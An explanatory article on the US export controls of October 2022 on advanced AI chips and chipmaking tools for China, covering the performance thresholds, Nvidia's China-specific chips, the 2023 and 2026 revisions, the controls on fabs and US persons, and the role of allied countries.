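# The October 7, 2022 US export controls on advanced AI chips to China

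## Why Washington restricted chip exports to all of China

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department released a rule that limits sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make advanced chips of any kind. The rule ended a long period in which Washington had mostly left the chip trade with China to the market. AI chips carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and developers train large AI models on thousands of them at once. In 2022 the best AI chips came from American designers, above all Nvidia.

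The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the measure as an interim final rule (BIS, 2022). It gave the urgency of countering China's actions as its reason for letting the restrictions take effect before the public could comment. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the agency's press release of the same day, lists three starting dates. The limits on chipmaking equipment applied immediately. From October 12, Americans needed a licence to support work at certain advanced chip factories in China. The controls on AI chips and supercomputers took effect on October 21.

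### How US export control works

Most American goods can be exported without a licence. For sensitive ones, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of products, software and technical knowledge, and decides which of them need a licence for which destination. How strict a control is depends on how officials review the applications. Exporters have a real chance under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial officials start from refusal and the exporter has to show a strong reason to grant the licence. BIS chose the presumption of denial for AI chips bound for China and kept that policy for the most powerful chips until January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

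A second instrument, the Entity List, restricts exports by buyer instead of by product. Exporters need a special licence to supply the foreign organisations on it, which a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments selects. The October 7 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. BIS had added four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed China used for nuclear weapons work.

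Both instruments had a gap, which the Trump administration discovered in 2019 when it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recalled in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that they argued their goods were not American exports because they had never been shipped from the United States. In 2020 the administration closed the gap for Huawei with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment.

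Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a powerful AI chip with American software and sends the design to a factory in Taiwan, which makes the chip with American machines and ships it to Shanghai. Although nothing has crossed a US border, the chip is the "direct product" of American software and equipment, so under the October 7 rule the factory needs a licence from BIS to ship it to China, and BIS will presumably refuse. A factory that ships the chip anyway risks losing its supply of American machines, which every advanced chip factory currently needs.

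The Bureau of Industry and Security also imposed controls earlier in the supply chain. A Chinese chip designer needs a US licence to send a design out of China if American software helped to produce it. Anyone abroad who receives an unlicensed design breaks US law by doing anything further with it. The bureau justified the rule by pointing to past cases in which chips from Chinese designers had ended up in Chinese military programmes.

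Officials were planning to use the foreign direct product rule against China when Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border in late 2021. According to The Wire China, the plan prompted Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, to ask why the United States shouldn't use the same rule against Russia. It did so immediately after the invasion in February 2022, making Russia the first target of the approach planned for China.

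### Why officials gave up on naming military buyers

Washington had already tried refusing chips only to China's military while still allowing sales to Chinese companies, but the military got around the ban. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a CSIS analysis of the October 7 rule, reports that direct sales stopped, but the university obtained the banned Xeons through shell companies and used them to build world-leading supercomputers.

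Any list of forbidden buyers can fail in the same way, because it covers only the buyers it names, and setting up a new shell company is cheap.

China's policy of military-civil fusion made the problem worse. The policy aims to remove the barriers between the armed forces and civilian research and commerce, so that the military can draw on the best commercial technology. An honest American exporter could therefore sell chips to a Chinese internet company without any way of knowing where they, or the AI systems that ran on them, would end up. Existing US controls on Americans' own activities generally applied only if the person knew about the forbidden use, and the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that fusion had weakened these controls for this reason.

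The Biden administration therefore stopped trying to separate military buyers from commercial ones. The ban on high-end AI chips covers the Chinese army, Chinese technology companies and, as Allen points out, even American companies that run data centres in China. A countrywide rule is much easier to enforce inside China because no buyer there can pass as a permitted one. It does not by itself stop buyers from using intermediaries in third countries.

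### "As large of a lead as possible"

The move to a country-wide ban came with a change of goal. In a speech on technology strategy in Washington on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the rule, Sullivan described the old approach as a "sliding scale" in which the United States needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, according to the White House text. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also drew a lesson from Russia, that export controls could wear down an adversary's abilities over time as well as serve as a preventive tool.

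Officials at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, had two reasons for thinking a two-generation lead in chips was not enough, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) history of Biden's China policy based largely on interviews with former officials. First, a buyer with enough older chips would soon match the computing power of the newest ones for training AI, particularly if it did not care much about cost or electricity. Second, the NSC's technology team assumed that AI capabilities grow exponentially with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have large effects later. The first reason is close to arithmetic, but the second was an uncertain prediction about how AI would develop, and the case for moving fast depended on it.

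Sullivan gave the policy its better-known slogan in an October speech on national security strategy. NZ Herald reported him as saying that critical technologies belonged in a "small yard" with a "high fence". CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) explains the metaphor to mean that strict controls should protect a narrow set of technologies with military uses, while broader commerce should continue.

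The two formulas are hard to reconcile. A small yard implies limited controls, but if the goal is the largest possible lead, any improvement in what China can buy or build becomes a reason to expand them. A former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that the "small yard" slogan meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration."

### The letters of August 2022

The public first learned of the new policy from two companies. On August 26, 2022, the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China or Russia its flagship chip, the A100, or the H100, a much stronger successor it was about to produce in volume. BIS used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a licence from a single company without writing a general rule. Lowenstein Sandler (2022), a law firm, noted that BIS rarely sends such letters and that the legal basis for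 this one was an unacceptable risk of military use.

Nvidia disclosed the restriction to investors on August 31. The restriction also covered future chips that performed roughly as well as the A100 or better, and any system that contained them. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that Nvidia's rival AMD had received a similar order for its top AI chip, the MI250, but that the older MI100 could still be sold.

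Nvidia said it could lose up to about $400 million of the Chinese sales in its outlook for one quarter if customers refused its other products or the government withheld licences, Converge Digest reported. AMD expected no material effect. The government soon let Nvidia keep transferring the technology it needed to develop the H100 in China, and keep using its Hong Kong facility for a year, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). The government announced no licence for Chinese customers.

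The Wire China found that officials wanted to impose the controls before Chinese companies could buy H100s. On August 2, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. One former official said the crisis created an "enabling environment" for the controls but denied that they were a response to it. The denial is credible because the Carnegie Endowment dates the initial plan to late 2021. The crisis probably affected the timing of the controls much more than their content.

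### Why a ban on chip sales alone looked self-defeating

For five weeks, outsiders knew only about the letters, and many of them thought the policy was a mistake. They argued that Chinese designers of AI chips could not win customers at home because Nvidia's and AMD's products were better, and that without customers they could not earn the money or reach the scale needed to catch up. In their view, forbidding the American sales would let Chinese designers win those customers. This would hurt Chinese data centres for a while but permanently benefit Chinese chip design.

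Nvidia's software added to the worry. Programmers write AI software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a customer who leaves it must solve many hard problems that CUDA already solves. This helps explain why Nvidia had an estimated 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. But the difficulty of leaving deters customers only while they can stay. A ban gives them all a reason, at the same time, to build an alternative together.

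Allen, writing for CSIS, called this reasoning sound. His answer was that the critics had seen only a quarter of the policy, and that the October 7 rule supplied the rest. He described four restrictions, each of which blocks the way around the one before:

1. China cannot buy the best AI chips. Chinese customers therefore turn to Chinese designers, as the critics predicted.
2. Those designers depend on American design software, which three companies dominate. If they use old or pirated copies, the foreign direct product rule still stops factories abroad from making their high-end chips.
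3. The designers must then use factories in China, which are less advanced and rely on American chipmaking tools. The rule cuts off the tools for advanced production.
4. China could try to build its own tools. The rule also restricts the American components that would go into them.

On this account, demand for Chinese chips rises but there are too few factories to make them. This is a good answer, but it depends almost entirely on the last two restrictions. The first two make Chinese-made chips more attractive, so if Chinese factories could still produce good chips in volume, the critics would be right. Allen himself saw weak points. China had been buying far more chipmaking equipment than it immediately needed because it expected a ban, and Cambricon, a capable Chinese designer of AI chips with customers that supplied military supercomputers, was not yet on the Entity List.

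### The dispute inside the government

Officials had made a version of the same argument among themselves for more than a year. Several of the officials who wrote the policy came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that had proposed controls on chips and chipmaking tools before Biden took office. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, ran technology policy at the NSC, and several former officials regard him as a key architect of the rule. The NSC had settled on its approach by the summer of 2021, and the rule came out in October 2022.

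The Carnegie Endowment attributes much of the delay to a split between departments. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy wanted broad restrictions. The Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and, most vocally, the Treasury were more reluctant. They all agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go and how well the controls would work.

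Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They preferred that China keep relying on American technology, because this would give the United States leverage in later negotiations over AI, and they feared that a cutoff would leave China almost as capable and no longer dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tended to agree, although her department had to write and enforce the rule. The NSC side replied that Xi Jinping's government was already replacing American chips and software as fast as it could, so continued sales would only help the Chinese military in the meantime. The two sides' factual disagreement was over whether China could build the necessary tools, and the NSC side cited research that it lacked the expertise.

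Biden sided with the NSC. Former officials told The Wire China that he had instructed his staff to use "a scalpel", though on technological competition with China in general his instruction was to "go for the jugular." The dispute still led the administration to choose a more cautious rollout with regular updates. Commerce and the White House clashed again in 2023 over where to set the revised chip threshold.

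These accounts rely heavily on anonymous interviews given after the controls had become famous, and former officials have an interest in looking far-sighted. The accounts are probably reliable about which departments took which side, but it is much harder to know how close Commerce came to winning.

### The reasons in the rule, and the reasons outside it

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives three main reasons in the rule for restricting AI chips and supercomputers. China uses them to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also uses them to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous military systems. And it uses AI surveillance tools to monitor its citizens without regard for their human rights.

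In its stated case for the rule, BIS treats AI as something that makes a rival state more dangerous. It does not mention AI safety concerns such as accidents or systems that escape human control, so its case would hold even if AI were perfectly safe in American hands.

Officials had a broader motive than the three in the text. Biden's advisers told the Carnegie Endowment that they saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. They expected it to bring economic and political power. Dean Ball, who helped write the second Trump administration's AI plan, called the military rationale "a nice lie" in The Wire China. He thought the controls were about economic competition and that the Chinese army would get the computing power it needed anyway.

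Ball was not in the Biden administration and is guessing at its motives. The Pentagon's worry about Chinese military progress was real, and so was the record of evasion since 2015. But a purely military aim would not have required the largest possible lead in a general-purpose technology. Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to hold back its technological rise. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a different worry among critics in the United States and allied countries, who feared that Washington had stretched "national security" so far that the "small yard" of restricted technologies would keep growing.

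## The chip threshold, Nvidia's A800 and H800, and the 2023 update

To restrict the most powerful AI chips, officials had to define them in numbers. The October 7 rule did this in a new entry on the US control list, 3A090, which covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Traffic to and from the chip's working memory did not count.
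- Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works with. A typical AI chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same result for either. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The bureau told exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, but they had to ignore the doubled figures that chipmakers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip saves work by skipping zeros.

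Gregory Allen explains in a CSIS analysis why the rule required both conditions. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so they need fast links as well as fast processing. Graphics cards for gaming can process quickly but have slow links, so the bandwidth condition kept them out of the rule. Requiring both conditions also meant that a manufacturer could keep a chip outside 3A090 by designing it to fail just one.

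### The separate control on supercomputers

The rule also restricted supercomputers, which it defined as systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and 41,600 cubic feet is the volume of a room 64 feet wide and 65 feet long with a 10-foot ceiling. Scientific simulations, including those of nuclear explosions, often need 64-bit precision, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

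Under the supercomputer control, an exporter who knows that a chip will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence, even if the chip falls outside 3A090. Nvidia's datasheet lists the A100's peak as 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 5,100 A100s in one compact system would reach 100 petaflops. The bureau expected the new chip controls to bring in about 1,600 more licence applications a year, but only five under the section that contains the supercomputer control.

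### How the A800 and H800 fell outside the rule

The A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 times 16 is 4,992, which is 4 percent above the processing limit. NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between chips, runs at 600 GB/s on the A100, exactly the bandwidth limit. Officials evidently based both limits on this chip, which was also the benchmark in their August 2022 letter to Nvidia.

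In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. Lenovo builds servers with both the A800 and the A100, and its technical publisher, Lenovo Press, states that the chips differ only in NVLink speed, which is 400 GB/s on the A800. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 gives the same figure. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same 16-bit speed as the A100, 312 trillion operations per second. The A800 therefore scored the same 4,992 as the A100, but its bandwidth was too low for the rule to apply. Even with the chip's ordinary 64 GB/s connection to the rest of the server, the total was only 464 GB/s.

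Nvidia did the same with the H100. Its main server version performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. It has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The H800, the version for China, has the same 16-bit speed but only 400 GB/s of bandwidth, so it too was outside 3A090. Nvidia also sharply reduced the H800's 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

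The H800 exposed the flaw in the test more clearly than the A800 did. The test set no limit on the processing power of chips with links slower than 600 GB/s, so Chinese companies that could not buy the A100 could buy the H800, which had three times as much AI processing power.

### What slower links cost, and how DeepSeek coped

A large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers often split the calculations in each layer among the eight chips in a server, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. Suppose the chips spend 10 percent of each training step on this exchange. The exchange takes 1.5 times as long on the A800 as on the A100, which makes the whole step 5 percent longer. It takes 2.25 times as long on the H800 as on the H100, which makes the step 12.5 percent longer.

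Those figures assume that the chips sit idle while they exchange data. If the chips can calculate during the exchange, the loss is smaller and may disappear. NVLink also mainly connects chips within a server. Data usually travels between servers over separate network equipment, which is slower than even the reduced NVLink and was unaffected by the new limit.

The best-documented example comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It reported training V3, a model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, or nearly two months on the whole cluster. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that part of it is divided into many small sub-networks and only a few of them process each word or word fragment. This reduces calculation but creates a lot of data traffic between servers, because the sub-networks are spread across many of them.

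DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic by sending each word fragment to at most four servers and by not splitting individual layers among chips in the way described above. They scheduled the work so that a chip could calculate on one batch of data while exchanging another, which kept much of the remaining traffic from delaying the calculations. They also wrote their own communication code and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to run it.

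Those 20 units are about 15 percent of the chip, a rough upper estimate of the processing power DeepSeek lost to communication. Faster NVLink would have recovered only part of this, because the same units also handled traffic between servers. The bandwidth limit made training harder and took up skilled engineers' time, but DeepSeek still got most of the benefit of an H100-class chip.

### Evasion or compliance

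Within weeks of the US government's decision to keep chips like the A100 from China, Nvidia was offering China a version of the A100 with slower links between chips. Critics saw this as evasion. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took a similar view in December 2023, when she warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it could still do AI, she would place it under export controls the next day.

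Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The claim about programming mattered legally because 3A090 also covered chips that were "programmable to have" 600 GB/s, so a software lock would not have been enough. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply with it.

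Nvidia has the better case on the law. The government consulted its technical advisory committees, published an exact limit, and told exporters how to calculate it. A company that designs a product to stay below that limit is complying with the rule, even if the result frustrates the officials who set it. But Nvidia's compliance defeated much of the rule's purpose, and the government responded by changing the test. The original test was mostly to blame, because chipmakers could choose which condition to fail, and slower links hurt them much less than slower processing.

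### The 2023 update

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) released its update to the 2022 rule on October 17, 2023. It had learned that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, so it dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. (In a reply to public comments in the same document, the bureau says the criterion remains, but the new limits do not include it.) A companion rule changed the controls on chipmaking tools, including lithography machines.

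The bureau kept the processing measure but named it total processing performance and defined it more clearly, because companies had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning of "operation". The scores of Nvidia's chips did not change. The update also introduced performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with modern, three-dimensional transistors.

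The most tightly controlled tier, 3A090.a, covers chips that meet either of these tests:

- total processing performance of 4,800 or more;
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more.

The bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0, just above the limit. If Nvidia split the design into three equal chips, each would score only 1,664, far below 4,800, but 3A090.a would still cover them because their density would still be 6.0. If Nvidia split it into four, each chip would score 1,248 and would not be covered. But a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, and more of the work would depend on the links between them.

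A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips that the bureau considered less powerful but still good enough for a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" to train large AI systems. It also has two tests:

- total processing performance of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92;
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

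A seller can export these chips to China without a full licence if it notifies the bureau first. The bureau and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale and can block it. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from both tiers if they score below 4,800. Those that score higher, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, can use the notification procedure.

The density limits mean that, in practice, a data-centre chip made from one piece of silicon has to score below 2,400, less than half the A100's score, to avoid the controls altogether. A data-centre chip that scores 2,400 falls outside both tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Today's lithography machines can print at most about 860 square millimetres as a single chip.

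| Chip | Total processing performance | NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Outside | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled (3A090.a) |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Outside | Controlled (3A090.a) |
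| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

The update also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Officials would generally approve applications for these countries but presume denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Exports to any country also needed a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or an embargoed country, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe could no longer buy the chips freely.

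The country list has continued to change. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a November 19, 2026 rule restored earlier country requirements and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted.

### The H20

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the processing capacity switched off, which keeps its density at about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

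Nvidia had reduced interconnect bandwidth in the A800 and H800 to keep their processing power. It cut the H20's processing power instead, and restored NVLink to its full 900 GB/s because the new test did not measure bandwidth. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100, about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's processing power, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But when a finished model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, which the H20 does very well.

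In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licences, although neither the H20 nor the technical case for restricting it had changed. In August it announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

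### The H200 and the cap on volume

In December 2025, President Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same processing power, which is more than three times the 2023 limit.

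The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) put the decision into practice. It kept the H200 under export controls but allowed case-by-case license review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a total processing performance of about 20,900, just under the limit.

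Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

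The new policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. Shipments from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China, which lets the laboratory test them there and the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change could reduce the per-chip performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The estimate treats the H200 as uncontrolled, but every sale still needs a licence and the number of chips is capped, so the figure is better read as the gap that would remain if the US and Chinese governments both allowed the sales.

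The Chinese government has so far let in few H200s. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more Chinese buyers had US licences but that deliveries were negligible. The first H200s arrived in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

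On November 17 Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but had stopped shipping them. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US rule that took effect two days later deals mainly with remote access to chips, and Morrison Foerster's summary lists no change to the case-by-case policy for the H200. The rule also extends the 2023 measure, total processing performance, to whole data centres that serve Chinese companies, with a limit of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s.

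## Controls on Chinese chip factories and the part played by allies

The limits on chip sales work only if Chinese chip factories, or fabs, cannot make enough good AI chips for the country's designers, led by Huawei. The October 7 rule placed two restrictions on what those fabs could buy.

The October 7 rule created control entry 3B090, a short list of chipmaking tools that need a licence for export to any buyer in China, whatever the buyer plans to make. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, described these tools as essential for high-end chips and available only from the United States.

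The rule also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, down to an ordinary pump or valve, if the supplier knows that it will help make chips at a Chinese fab that has passed one of these limits:

- logic chips, the processors that do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres (nm) or below with non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, the fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, at 18 nm half-pitch or less;
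- NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and drives, with 128 layers or more.

A non-planar transistor stands up from the surface of the silicon rather than lying flat, so it leaks less current. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip. Suppliers also need a licence if they do not know what a fab makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will deny licences for Chinese-owned fabs, but decides case by case for fabs owned by multinational companies.

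The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the tool list to add only about 50 licence applications a year and the fab ban about 25. Few Chinese fabs had passed the limits, and suppliers have little reason to apply when they expect a refusal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) define a fab as a single building. One restricted production line brings the whole building under the ban, but a neighbouring building that makes only older chips is exempt. A company can exploit this by carrying half-finished wafers (the silicon discs on which fabs make chips) from one building to the other. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had built a bridge for wafers between a restricted building in Shanghai and an unrestricted one next door.

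### The restriction on US persons

Both controls depend on US jurisdiction over the goods. A Japanese machine with few American parts generally falls outside it, so the rule also restricted the people who might deliver or repair such a machine. The legal reasoning has four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 tells the bureau to control Americans' activities related to nuclear weapons, missiles, other weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. This power does not depend on where the goods come from.
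2. Those controls normally require knowledge of the forbidden use, which military-civil fusion often hides.
3. The bureau can remove the need for knowledge by informing people that an activity carries a risk of supporting such a use. It can do this by letter, but on October 7 it informed all US persons at once by writing the notice into the regulations.
4. The notice says that they need a licence to ship goods outside US jurisdiction, help ship them or service them, if this would help a Chinese fab make chips beyond the limits. For equivalents of the listed tools, they need one whoever the buyer is.

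A "US person" is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual (such as a refugee), a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States. An American who works for a Japanese toolmaker therefore needs a licence to repair a Japanese machine at an advanced Chinese fab, but a Japanese colleague from Tokyo does not.

The connection to weapons is loose because almost any advanced processor, including one in a games console, could help model nuclear explosions or missile flight.

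### What companies did in October 2022

The restriction took effect on October 12, five days after its release, and companies reacted before they knew exactly what it covered. American toolmakers had dozens of employees at the fab of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of NAND memory. KLA and Lam Research temporarily withdrew their staff, stopped supporting the machines already there and paused new installations, according to Asia Economy's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reports that Applied Materials was also pulling out staff.

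ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography (the step that prints circuit patterns with light), told its US employees to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which chip factories the rule affected. TechCentral reported that the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, also told employees with US nationality to stop work on research projects (Gordon, 2022, *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*). YMTC asked American staff to resign. Fudzilla reported that another chipmaker, in Shanghai, had its American employees work from home while it negotiated the departure of several who would not give up their passports.

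On October 14 a far more dramatic version spread online, claiming that every American executive and engineer in Chinese chip manufacturing had resigned the day before, paralysing the industry overnight. It came from a Chinese thread that the analyst Jordan Schneider posted in English and *This Is What Annihilation Looks Like* republished.

Some Americans at Chinese chip companies lost their jobs after the October 2022 controls, but the claim that all of them quit in one day was false. The Wall Street Journal found 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, according to Jeong, in *What about US export controls... "At least 43 Americans hold executive positions"*. Nikkei Asia thought the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Both newspapers were counting people at risk, not resignations. Many of the people who left YMTC's fab worked for American suppliers,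 which had withdrawn them without anyone resigning.

On October 28 the bureau published guidance that narrowed the restriction to three activities: authorising shipments to advanced Chinese fabs, delivering the goods, and servicing them. The guidance excluded clerical work, as well as development or production work not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items. On that reading, an American engineer employed by a Chinese fab to improve its manufacturing process might not have needed a licence. Companies had already sent people home by then, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff remarked that the guidance would have been useful on October 7, or at least on October 12.

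### Exemptions for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

The limits also covered foreign companies with large fabs in China. Samsung made roughly 40 percent of its NAND in Xi'an, and its South Korean rival SK Hynix made a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had a fab in Nanjing. The US government let all three keep receiving American tools for a year. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* contrasts this with the treatment of YMTC, whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial for similar equipment.

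A year's permission was too short for fabs that companies equip and upgrade over decades. In October 2023 the Commerce Department gave Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission by making them "validated end users", approved buyers whose suppliers don't need individual licences. TSMC received the same status in 2024. Meanwhile, in an essay in *The Post-October 7 World*, a collection by Allen, Yeon and colleagues, Wonho Yeon urged South Korea to coordinate its export controls with the United States more closely, but quietly.

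The Trump administration called the permissions a "Biden-era loophole" and withdrew them at the end of 2025, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Annual licences with quantity limits replaced them. These allow the fabs to keep running but not to upgrade their technology or expand.

That distinction soon caused a dispute over SK Hynix's NAND fab in Dalian. Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the company wanted to install American tools in an empty cleanroom there, and argued that this was allowed because it would not be building a new facility. Officials appeared to see the plan as an expansion. SK Hynix had a strong bargaining position because its American subsidiary, Solidigm, was planning to invest about $45 billion in two New York fabs and wanted the profits from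 Dalian to help pay for them.

The Commerce Department neither formally refused the licences nor granted them. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported on December 4, 2026, that Solidigm had dropped the New York project, partly because the NAND market had weakened. It also described growing competition from YMTC. Freezing the Korean fabs keeps newer American tools out of China, but may also leave more of the market to YMTC, the Chinese company the controls were meant to hold back.

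### Why Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan

American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking tool, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon make the advanced lithography machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied Materials in other steps. US export law generally applies to a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. ASML could therefore keep shipping many machines from the Netherlands, as long as no US person took part in a restricted sale.

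According to *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022), the Biden administration had pressed other countries to adopt similar controls but went ahead without public commitments from them. This put American toolmakers at a disadvantage. Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, while ASML expected little direct effect. Air Freight News (2022) reported that ASML's shares rose more than 8 percent in a day and Lam's slipped. If foreign companies had then replaced the missing American tools, American companies would have lost their customers with little effect on China's capability.

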